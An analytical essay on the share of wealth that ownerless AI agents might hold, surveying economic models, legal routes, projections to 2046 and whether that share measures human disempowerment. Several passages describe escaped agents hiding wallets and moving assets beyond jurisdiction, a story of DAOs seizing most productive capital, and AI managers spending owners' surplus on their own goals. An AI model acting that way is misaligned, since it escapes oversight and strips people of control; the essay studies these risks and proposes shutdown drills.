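Borrowing alone can widen the difference in growth. Suppose a data service returns 20 per cent a year on investment. An agent that has $1 million and can't borrow earns $200,000. A company with $1 million can borrow another million at 8 per cent, earn $400,000 and pay $80,000 in interest, for a return of 32 per cent on its own money. Borrowing also magnifies losses, but the company can choose whether to borrow. Lenders on blockchains will lend to an anonymous wallet, though they usually require collateral worth more than the loan.

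An agent without a human principal may also be shut out of the best investments. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after AI can do all work, points out that fast-growing companies often stay private and raise money from large investors who can afford to study them. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. An agent with a few thousand dollars can't buy into a private funding round, and a founder would have little reason to accept an anonymous investor that can't sign a contract.

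Trammell and Patel expect this to make the rich richer. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, says their argument combines several separate questions, including how investment returns differ. If AI gave small investors the same returns as large ones, ownerless agents would have one fewer disadvantage, though they would still need someone willing to sell to them.

Legal identity could change most of this. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two ways to make agents accountable. The first is to require every agent that enters into a contract to have a registered human or organisation that is legally responsible for what it does. This would shut ownerless agents out of lawful business and widen the growth gap, *h*. Hadfield and Koh see a difficulty with this requirement, because the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee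 nor control.

The second way is to give agents legal personhood, as corporations have. Each agent would need assets in its own name and under its control, so that a court could seize them to pay damages. Personhood would make it easier for agents to borrow and invest, and would let people give them money openly. It would also make their wealth easier to find and seize. Their share of wealth would probably still rise, because lawful agents would lose only what they owed.

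### What an agent gains by having nobody to pay

An ownerless agent pays no dividends. If it earns the same return as a company that distributes 5 per cent of its value each year, its wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster. If it also avoids tax, it gains another 5 points when both earn 20 per cent and the company pays a quarter of its profit in tax. These advantages are modest. With a lead of 5 points, a share of wealth would take about 230 years to grow from one ten-millionth to 1 per cent.

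Saving matters far more if returns are high. Leaving aside income from work, wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of the return that the owner saves. The table compares agents that save everything with people who save 60 per cent, an invented figure, when both earn the same return:

| Yearly return | Lead in growth | Years from one ten-millionth to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 576 |
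| 50% | 20 points | 58 |
| 100% | 40 points | 29 |

At present returns, saving can't give an agent a large share of wealth within any period worth forecasting. But Trammell and Patel think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. Today, each extra machine is worth less when there are too few workers to use it, which holds returns down. Once machines can do the workers' jobs too, people can keep adding machines without returns falling so quickly.

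Even then, agents would compete with the most patient humans as well as average ones. Trammell and Patel argue that the world's capital will go to those who start out richest, save the most, invest for long-run growth and can commit to continuing. As the most patient humans come to own more of all human wealth, the average saving rate across that wealth rises, and the agents' advantage shrinks.

Ownerless agents could match such people on everything except starting wealth. They have no heirs to spend the fortune, and Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a fixed policy than a person. But investing for long-run growth is hard for a small agent. The Kelly rule is the standard guide to what fraction of wealth to risk on each bet. For a bet that doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise, the best fraction is a fifth, and wealth then grows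 by about 2 per cent per bet in the long run. Someone who stakes half their wealth each time loses about 3 per cent per bet, even though the odds are favourable. An agent with $500 and running costs of $200 a week is in effect staking 40 per cent of its wealth on finding customers in the first week.

Ownerless agents may also enter markets that companies avoid because the law is unclear, a licence costs too much or a scandal would hurt the owner's other business. With fewer competitors, profit margins could be high. But a small market limits how much wealth anyone can build there, and an illegal one attracts the police, so agents there may grow faster but are also removed more often. They could reduce that risk by moving assets out of reach. Trammell and Patel mention that new technology may let capital operate in international waters or outer space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

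Companies with owners probably grow faster than ownerless agents. Paying no dividends or tax would add perhaps 10 percentage points a year to an agent's growth at a 20 per cent return, but companies' access to credit alone could outweigh that. Companies can also reinvest all their profits, as many young ones do, whereas an agent can't choose to have a legal identity. Ownerless agents would be most likely to grow faster if returns rose sharply, courts let agents hold property and governments recovered little of the agents' money.

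### When software favours its own kind

Another argument for faster growth is natural selection. Software that puts more of its output into making copies of itself will spread, even if it is no better at anything people want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that a competitive market can fail to stop this.

In the model, people own every firm and all the electricity. A firm decides how much electricity to give its machine, and the machine's software divides the output between goods for people and new machines with the same software. In an efficient economy, each machine replaces itself once and the rest of its output goes to people. Occasionally a small error produces software that makes slightly too many machines.

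If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, they pay less for the faulty ones. Firms then give those machines less electricity, so the machines reproduce too slowly and disappear.

The result changes completely when buyers have an imperfect signal, however accurate. A smaller error gives the software a smaller advantage, but it is also harder to detect, and the market's penalty for it falls faster than the advantage. Suppose the advantage is proportional to the size of the error and the penalty to its square. An error of 1 per cent then brings an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.0001. Small errors therefore always spread, followed by slightly larger ones. In the model's only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a failure of the price system to direct resources to the right use.

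This suggests that self-promoting agents could have a lasting lead, but the conditions are extreme. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a short response on an economics blog, suggests adding rising costs to the model, which would make it harder for machines that mostly copy themselves to keep expanding, and a richer set of contracts that people could use to control them. Real owners can also retrain or replace a whole line of software when they discover a fault, much as breeders select animals for their usefulness to people. Nobody does this for ownerless agents, so the argument for a lasting lead may apply better to them than to the owned machines in the model.

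In the model, the share of wealth held by agents without human principals is always zero, because people own every firm even when they consume nothing.

### Capital that already has no individual owner

Some wealth already belongs to no individual. None of it belongs to AI agents, but it gives some idea of how such wealth builds up and lasts.

| Kind of capital | Who can direct it? | Who has a claim on its surplus? | How it grows |
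|---|---|---|---|
| Danish industrial foundation | Its board | Whoever its charter names, often science or charity | Profits of the companies it controls |
| University endowment | The university | The university | Investment returns and gifts |
| Lost bitcoin | Nobody | Nobody | Only when its price rises |

Danish industrial foundations control companies but have no shareholders or members of their own. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Capital without an individual owner can therefore last well over a century and compete with ordinary companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds most of the company's votes with a minority of its shares, so its control is greater than its wealth would suggest.

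These foundations typically began with an existing business given by a founder, rather than starting with a small sum and outgrowing their rivals. The law has protected their ownership ever since. In the model's terms, they had a large inflow and almost no removal. They also have human boards, which is probably one reason courts and business partners trust them. An agent could have the same kind of start if a founder left it a company and the law let it keep the shares.

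Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. Large funds can hire better managers and have more investments to choose from. If the same pattern held for agents, hundreds of small wallets would earn lower returns than one large fund. Agents could pool their money to earn more, but a single pool would be easier to find and seize.

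Spending also limits the growth of endowments and foundations. US foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel expect this requirement to become nearly meaningless if returns are many times higher. They expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, particularly those that commit to spending slowly. Such institutions might well employ AI to manage their money, but they would become ownerless only if no human trustee could direct the AI and nobody had a claim on the surplus. A founder who distrusted future trustees might want this arrangement.

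Lost bitcoin is closer to the definition, since nobody controls it or benefits from it. Suppose three million of the 21 million coins that can ever exist are lost for good, and each is worth $100,000. Together they would be worth $300 billion, or about 0.06 per cent of personal wealth, nearly 6,000 times the starting share used above. This wealth has no effect on the economy beyond making other coins scarcer. It can't be reinvested, and its share changes only with the price. An ownerless agent that stopped running with coins in its wallet could leave behind the same kind of money, and an observer who added up old wallets would count it as wealth held by ownerless agents.

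In all three cases, the wealth came from people who gave it away or lost it. This suggests that the inflow, *i*, deserves more attention than scenarios in which a tiny agent makes a fortune by trading. The inflow could be very uneven. If a billionaire left $10 billion to an agent with no human trustees, the ownerless share would rise in one day to about 0.002 per cent, more than 190 times the starting share.

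### Projections to 2036 and 2046

The table starts from an ownerless share of one ten-millionth at the end of 2026. The first row uses the model with transfers, in which $518 million a year becomes ownerless at today's level of wealth, people recover 30 per cent of ownerless wealth each year, and ownerless wealth grows 10 percentage points slower than human wealth. The other rows assume that ownerless wealth, after removals, grows faster than human wealth by a constant margin.

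| Assumption | End of 2036 | End of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth, with transfers | 0.00025% | 0.00025% |
| Lead of 10 points | 0.00003% | 0.00007% |
| Lead of 50 points | 0.0015% | 0.2% |
| Lead of 100 points | 0.2% | 98% |

The last figure shows a limit of the method. Once a group owns much of the economy, its returns are close to the economy's average, so it can't keep a lead of 100 points. The bottom row is therefore believable only while the group's share is small.

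Ownerless agents seem most likely to hold less than 0.001 per cent of world wealth in 2036 (about $5 billion at today's level of wealth). To exceed that share, their wealth would have to grow about 46 percentage points a year faster than world wealth for ten years, after removals, or they would need an inflow of roughly $2 billion a year at the rates in the first row. One very large gift could also raise them above it, as could a jump in the price of a token that an agent held, though the agent might not be able to sell at that price.

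The estimate for 2046 is much less certain. Twenty years is long enough for courts to recognise agents as owners, or for automation to raise returns to unprecedented levels. Either change could turn a growth gap into a lead, and the first row would no longer be the default.

### What the multipolar models assume about ownership

In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems hold power and none dominates. Economists and AI researchers have described several such scenarios, but none includes a figure for the share of wealth that ownerless AIs would hold. The implied share depends largely on who owns the AI, which in some scenarios is assumed from the start.

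Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, comes closest to modelling the share directly. His framework treats humans and machines as two kinds of entity that both supply labour and use up resources to maintain themselves or multiply. Output depends on human labour, machine labour and something nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy, and the two groups divide everything the economy produces:

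$$X^h+X^m=Y=F(A^hL^h,\;A^mL^m,\;T)$$

Here *X* is what each group uses, *A* its productivity, *L* its labour and *T* the fixed resource. More machines mean fewer resources for people unless the machines are productive enough to add more than they use, in which case both groups can grow up to a point.

Machines in this framework can hold resources in their own right, which Korinek compares to emancipation. They might start with an endowment, or accumulate wealth because they are more productive or more patient. They might also take resources outside the market, as a computer virus does. The framework allows for an economy that consists only of machines, so the ownerless share in it can be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Narrowing that range would require estimates of endowments, productivity and saving rates.

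According to an article from the Darden School of Business, Korinek estimates that the machine economy grew at double-digit rates over about a decade while the human economy almost stagnated. A 10-point difference in growth rates would raise a share of wealth from one ten-millionth to 1 per cent in 115 years. But the machines in this estimate are mainly technology companies such as Google and Facebook, which have shareholders. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, argues that those shareholders have very limited control. They still have a claim on the surplus, so the companies' wealth doesn't count towards the ownerless share.

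Hadfield and Koh's chapter surveys questions for economists and leaves ownership unsettled. Of the two legal routes it describes, mandatory registration would keep the share of wealth lawfully held by ownerless agents near zero, while legal personhood would permit a share of any size.

Most of the agents discussed in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) work for users, who would own whatever their agents earned. The paper also predicts that even larger numbers will operate "independently of individual humans". That description fits agents that work for companies as well as agents with no owner, and the paper doesn't estimate how many of each there will be.

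Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with how open the agents' economy should be to the human one. They call it permeable if events in one can affect the other, and they discuss giving agents their own currency to keep the two partly separate. In a sealed economy, an agent could be rich in that currency and own nothing that people value. Its holdings would count towards the ownerless share only at the rate it could exchange them for ordinary money, and regulators could limit that exchange.

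*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories about a "production web" of automated companies. Competition pushes every company to automate, regardless of which jobs are automated first, until the web can operate without people. In three of the stories, the companies still have human boards, but the boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve them. If these companies also have human shareholders, the share of wealth without human owners stays near zero on paper throughout.

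In the fourth story, developers use open-source software to launch decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by code on a blockchain. The DAOs broker deals between companies and keep a cut. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they do business with almost every major company. Later, one buys controlling stakes in real estate companies, and by the second year three DAOs are covering the Earth with self-copying factories. The DAOs have no owners in the story, so they would hold most of the world's productive capital by the end.

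To go from one ten-millionth to half of all wealth in 18 months, the DAOs would need a lead of about 1,070 percentage points a year in continuously compounded growth, which multiplies the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's by roughly 45,000 annually. Critch takes no position on how quickly this could happen, and the point about competition doesn't depend on the speed.

Growth is nearly as fast in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson. Its ems are computer emulations of particular human brains, and their economy might double every month or so. Ems can own property, while ordinary humans mostly live on the income from capital they already have. The definition of an ownerless agent doesn't settle whether an em counts as human, so it's unclear whether em wealth counts as ownerless. Hanson expects the era to last perhaps only a year or two of calendar time. If human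 wealth grew a tenth slower than em wealth, the ratio of em to human wealth would rise only about fivefold in two years. Humans who began with nearly everything could therefore still own a large part of the economy.

Trammell and Patel assume that people own all the AI. In their essay, even future entrepreneurs are capital that people own and pass down. They project extreme inequality among humans, but their assumption sets the share of wealth held by ownerless AIs at zero. A commenter on the essay objects that AIs will probably end up owning most capital themselves, and cites Beren in support.

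| Model | Who owns the AI | Ownerless share |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Machines can hold resources themselves | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| Hadfield and Koh | Depends on the law | No figure |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Mostly users, with other agents' owners unclear | No figure |
| Critch, stories with human boards | Companies | Near zero if people hold the shares |
| Critch, story with DAOs | Nobody | No figure, but most capital by the end |
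| Hanson | Ems can own property | Depends on whether ems count as human |
| Trammell and Patel | People | Zero by assumption |
| Ely and Szentes | People | Zero by assumption |

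## Whether the share measures the exclusion of humans

The ownerless share is a poor measure of how far an economy of AI systems excludes people. A high share would usually be a warning of exclusion, but a low share doesn't show that people are included, because it requires only that each agent has some human owner. The share would be zero even if a thousand people owned everything, or if owners had no idea what their agents were doing.

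### From principals to exclusion

If machines come to do nearly all the work, few people will be able to earn a wage. People could still take part in the economy through agents that invest their savings, run their companies and negotiate their purchases. An ownerless agent acts on nobody's behalf, so it seems that humans neither direct nor benefit from whatever it holds. The total of these holdings would then measure how much of the economy excludes humans.

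This argument needs four premises:

1. People take part in the economy only through agents that act for them.
2. An agent with a principal does what the principal wants and hands over what it earns.
3. People gain nothing from ownerless agents.
4. A dollar that ownerless agents hold matters equally wherever it is, and it doesn't matter which people hold the rest.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what has to be true for AI systems' gaining power to mean that humans lose it. The four premises are meant to establish that link for wealth, but each has exceptions.

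People don't yet depend on agents to take part in the economy. According to Trammell and Patel, capital has historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries, and labour the rest. Full automation would make the premise closer to true, but it would also leave out anyone who had no capital to begin with. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no stocks in 2022.

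Agents with principals don't always serve them well either. Hadfield and Koh note that people can't specify everything they want, so an agent's choices will differ somewhat from its principal's. They cite a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of partners on people's behalf. In the model, when many traits matter, even small errors in the clones make the results worse than meeting two people in person. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people with weaker assistants could lose a little in every transaction. Most of that money would go to other people, so it wouldn't affect the ownerless share.

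A simple formula shows how much these gaps can matter. Let *s* be the ownerless share, *f* the fraction of the surplus from owned AI that reaches its owners, and *g* the fraction of the surplus from ownerless AI that reaches people in some other way. If both kinds of AI earn the same surplus per dollar, the fraction of the total that benefits people is

$$B=(1-s)\,f+s\,g$$

The fraction of the surplus that bypasses people, 1 − *B*, equals *s* for every value of *s* only if *f* is 1 and *g* is 0. If *s* is 5 per cent, *f* is 90 per cent and *g* is 30 per cent, then 13 per cent of the surplus bypasses people, and most of that 13 per cent comes from agents that have owners.

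### Two economies

The formula doesn't account for who the owners are, which can matter much more. Two hypothetical economies each have 8 billion people and $100 trillion of AI capital. In the widely held economy, ownerless agents have 5 per cent of the capital, and people share the rest equally. In the thousand-owner economy, a thousand people own 99 per cent, and everyone else shares the last 1 per cent equally.

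| | Widely held | A thousand owners |
|---|---|---|
| Ownerless share | 5% | 0% |
| Typical person's AI capital | $11,875 | $125 |
| Yearly income from it at a 5% return | $594 | $6.25 |
| Capital not held by the poorer 99% of people | 6% | 99% |

The thousand-owner economy counts as more inclusive because its ownerless share is lower, but a typical person there has about a hundredth as much capital as one in the widely held economy. The ownerless share in the widely held economy would have to rise to 99 per cent for a typical person there to have as little.

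This ranking is defensible. The thousand owners are people, so they can spend their money, give it away or leave it to their children, and courts and tax offices know how to reach them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* regards extreme concentration of power as a serious danger, but still distinguishes it from a future in which all humans lose power. For someone who cares only whether the human species keeps control, a share of zero is better than 5 per cent. But most people who worry about exclusion also care whether they themselves will have any income or influence.

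The thousand owners might also have little reason to share. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that lives on revenue from AI to one that lives on oil. Neither state depends on its citizens' work, so each has less reason to look after them. The paper overstates its case when it says most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that a government can pay its citizens generously and still give them little say in how they are governed.

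The second economy exaggerates a real pattern. Fewer than 60,000 people control three times as much wealth as the poorer half of humanity, according to the World Inequality Report 2026 (reported in the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*). In the United States, the richest 1 per cent of households owned 31.7 per cent of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the largest share since records began in 1989, according to CBS News.

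Automation could increase inequality much further. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The highest national income coefficient that Trammell and Patel report is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They think full automation without redistribution could raise the coefficient to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The coefficient for AI capital in the thousand-owner economy is about 0.99.

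### Gains from agents that nobody owns

Ownerless agents can also benefit people. They buy electricity, servers and services from companies that people own, and governments may be able to tax the agents. A general tax doesn't make the state an agent's principal, just as income tax doesn't make it a worker's owner.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, analyse the most extreme case. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital, spends some of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Humans have no other income, so they live entirely on a tax on the entity's capital. A high tax gives people more now but slows the growth of everything they could tax later, and the best rate in the simplest version is

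$$\tau^{*}=1-\beta$$

Here β measures how much people value next year's consumption relative to this year's. It is usually about 0.96, which gives a tax of 4 per cent a year.

Suppose AI capital yields 25 per cent a year and the entity is as patient as people. Each year it then spends 20 per cent of output on its own goals and pays 19 per cent to people, so its capital grows by about 15 per cent. The ownerless share is 100 per cent, yet human consumption doubles about every five years.

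*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments could easily tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. The two proposals differ less than their rates do, because a tax on capital takes a larger percentage of income than of capital. In the example, a 4 per cent tax on capital takes about 24 per cent of the entity's income after its own spending. In another version that Korinek and Lockwood give, where people are less willing to wait for higher consumption, the best rate is about 11 per cent, which takes roughly 63 per cent of that income.

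All these figures assume that the state can collect the tax. It could tax an agent with a registered name and a bank account, but would struggle with one that hides its wallets and moves between servers. The gains from ownerless agents therefore depend on whether they operate inside the law.

People can also grow richer while their share of wealth falls. If the world's $518 trillion of personal wealth grew by 5 per cent a year, it would reach about $2,240 trillion in 30 years. If ownerless agents then held the same amount, the human share would have fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 50, but people would be more than four times as rich. Beren expects something like this in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, with almost everyone living in great abundance while humanity's share shrinks towards zero.

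Humans' falling share matters even if growth makes everyone richer, because some things stay scarce. If agents outbid people for land and energy, a person with four times as much money might get less of both. The share also matters for relative power, since whoever controls most of the wealth can usually outspend everyone else in politics. A commenter on Beren's essay doubts that a peaceful loss of power is necessarily bad, and suggests that AI agents might deserve control of the future as human children do. That argument is about whether exclusion matters and doesn't affect how to measure it.

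### Owners who control nothing

An agent can have a principal on paper who has almost no say in what it does. Beren notes that investors already have limited control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business and concentrate on one firm, while investors spread their money over many. AI managers would probably reduce that control further, and people could lose it irreversibly in practice long before they lost legal ownership.

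Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument of this kind in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe two things that keep society working in people's interests. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that governments and companies need people to function, so they have to take some account of what people want. AI can weaken both as it replaces human labour and thinking.

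They expect this to happen in the economy, in culture and in the state, and losses in each to worsen losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their money to influence what people read and which laws pass. This could all happen without any AI system seizing power or any owner giving up legal title, so the ownerless share could stay at zero throughout.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) is sceptical of the paper it responds to, and questions whether humans were ever in control. It predicts that AI will be decentralised, with many human owners and checks and balances, because copying a good model has become so cheap. It also objects that the paper never shows why AI systems would collude against people. It argues that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against one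 person.

The point about collusion doesn't apply, because the paper describes a process that needs no coordination. A thousand companies can each replace their workers for their own reasons. The prediction that ownership will be widespread is more relevant, but cheap models don't guarantee that outcome. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for publicly traded stock in the United States at well over 0.9.

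*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more serious difficulty for the economic part of the argument, which is that AI systems have no obvious way to acquire capital. If people stop earning wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are human. Competition doesn't force them to give up their capital, because an owner can let an AI run a business without oversight and still keep the profit. The essay also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies are unlikely to let competition disempower them if they have truthful AI advisers to warn them.

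The essay guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If so, the ownerless share is a poor warning sign of the most likely dangers. Concentration of power among humans wouldn't raise the share, and a sudden AI takeover might raise it only when it was too late to respond.

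The essay sketches one way everyone might lose. Many companies compete, and the ones that hand the most control to AI do best. Their owners come to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on pointless goals of its own. People who object use AI less, so they fall behind. The owners could take back control, but they no longer want to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their influence slipping may strike, vote, boycott or pass laws, and many past trends reversed when people resisted them. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the ownerless share or any other indicator too far. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, automation weakens some means of resistance, such as strikes, which have little effect on a company with no workers.

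Even without control, an owner may get the money. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter admits to having little idea what the companies they own shares in are doing, but expects AI-run companies to pay shareholders most of the surplus anyway, much as companies do now. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses AI-run corporations with human owners, adds that an owner would be reluctant to let an AI spend the company's assets on goals the owner doesn't share. Both arguments hold only if owners can tell where the money is going.

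### Small shares in critical places

An agent's wealth can also be a poor guide to how much people depend on it. If ownerless agents held 0.1 per cent of a country's capital but ran the software that balances its power grid, they would have far more influence than agents with 5 per cent of its capital in gold. Copies of one agent can be a particular problem because they may all make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh mention the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that cut the value of shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

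A measure could allow for this by weighting each agent by what people would lose if it stopped or refused to cooperate. An agent with $1 million that could cause $1 billion of damage by stopping would count for $1 billion, while one that people could replace within an hour would count for very little. However, these weights can't simply be added up. If one agent runs a factory's electricity supply and another runs its water supply, either can stop all of the factory's production, so a total would count the same output twice.

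### Four kinds of AI capital

Splitting AI capital into four parts deals with several of these problems. The dividing line between wide and narrow ownership is arbitrary, but drawing it at the richest 1 per cent is convenient because statistics on their wealth already exist.

| Part | What it includes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Widely owned | Capital that benefits people outside the richest 1 per cent | Household surveys, pension and fund records |
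| Narrowly owned | Capital that benefits the richest 1 per cent | The same surveys, tax and company records |
| Owned in name only | Capital whose legal owners can't effectively direct it and don't receive most of its surplus | Tests of whether owners can change its goals, replace its managers and withdraw money |
| Ownerless | Capital that ownerless agents hold | Wallet records, proofs about who holds the keys, court and police recoveries |

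An AI managing capital that a human owns in name only still obeys a valid order from the owner, though the owner might not know what to order or might rely on the AI for advice. An escaped agent does not obey such orders, so its capital counts as ownerless. A shareholder who never votes but receives the profits is a real owner. Treating passive investors as owners in name only would put a large part of today's stock market in that category.

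The widely held economy is 95 per cent widely owned and 5 per cent ownerless, while the thousand-owner economy is 1 per cent widely owned and 99 per cent narrowly owned. The full split makes it clear that the widely held economy is more inclusive, even though it has the larger ownerless share.

Data on how widely ownership is spread are already fairly good, at least in the United States. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. That figure doesn't show how widely people own stocks, but Federal Reserve data show how much the richest hold. *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) puts the stock and mutual fund holdings of the richest 0.1 per cent at $13.3 trillion in early 2026, up 18 per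 cent in a year. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) shows that the total net worth of the richest 1 per cent grew by 11 per cent over the same period, to $55.0 trillion.

These statistics cover companies of every kind, so someone would have to estimate how much of each company's capital is AI. Ownership in name only is much harder to measure. Dividends show that some money reaches the owners, but a company could pay a steady dividend while its AI managers spent most of the surplus on projects the owners didn't understand.

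### Labour, consumption and the power to stop

Labour's share of income is another indicator, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to trace ownership. It already appears in national accounts, and it would probably fall early, while people still had time to respond. It also shows how much governments and companies depend on workers, which matters a great deal to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But under full automation it falls to zero whether everyone owns the machines or only a thousand people do.

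Human consumption as a share of output comes closer to measuring benefit. It would reveal a failure that the ownerless share misses in Ely and Szentes' model, where people own every firm but consume nothing. It works less well when an economy is growing fast. Korinek and Lockwood's model also covers a non-profit that runs AI entirely for human benefit. The table compares the non-profit with an AI entity that has its own goals, at the same 25 per cent yield as before.

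| Who owns all the capital | Ownerless share | Labour's share | Human consumption as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI entity that pays a 4% tax | 100% | 0% | 19% |
| An AI entity that pays no tax | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A non-profit that serves people | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Consumption clearly distinguishes the taxed entity from the untaxed one, while the ownerless share does not. But at first it barely distinguishes the taxed entity from the non-profit, because even the non-profit reinvests most of its output for people's future benefit. After 20 years, people served by the non-profit would consume about 2.4 times as much as people taxing the entity.

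A consumption share also does not identify who consumes or who is in control. The power to stop or redirect AI systems is the most direct indicator of control. A regulator could measure it by running drills that order a sample of important systems to pause or change goals, and recording how many complied and how long they took. The drills should include systems that work too fast for a person to follow. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so safeguards often have to be in place beforehand.

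The number of decisions that humans make would be a worse indicator. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI might be better at getting them what they want. People's ability to change course if the AI stops doing so matters more than how many decisions they make.

A successful shutdown drill still wouldn't prove that people could turn a system off without losing services they depend on. A city might need only a minute to shut down the AI that runs its water supply, but have no one left who knows how to run the pumps. Drills would therefore need to record whether essential services kept working. They would also need to record who was able to order the shutdown, because in the thousand-owner economy every system might stop on command, but only its owner could give that command.
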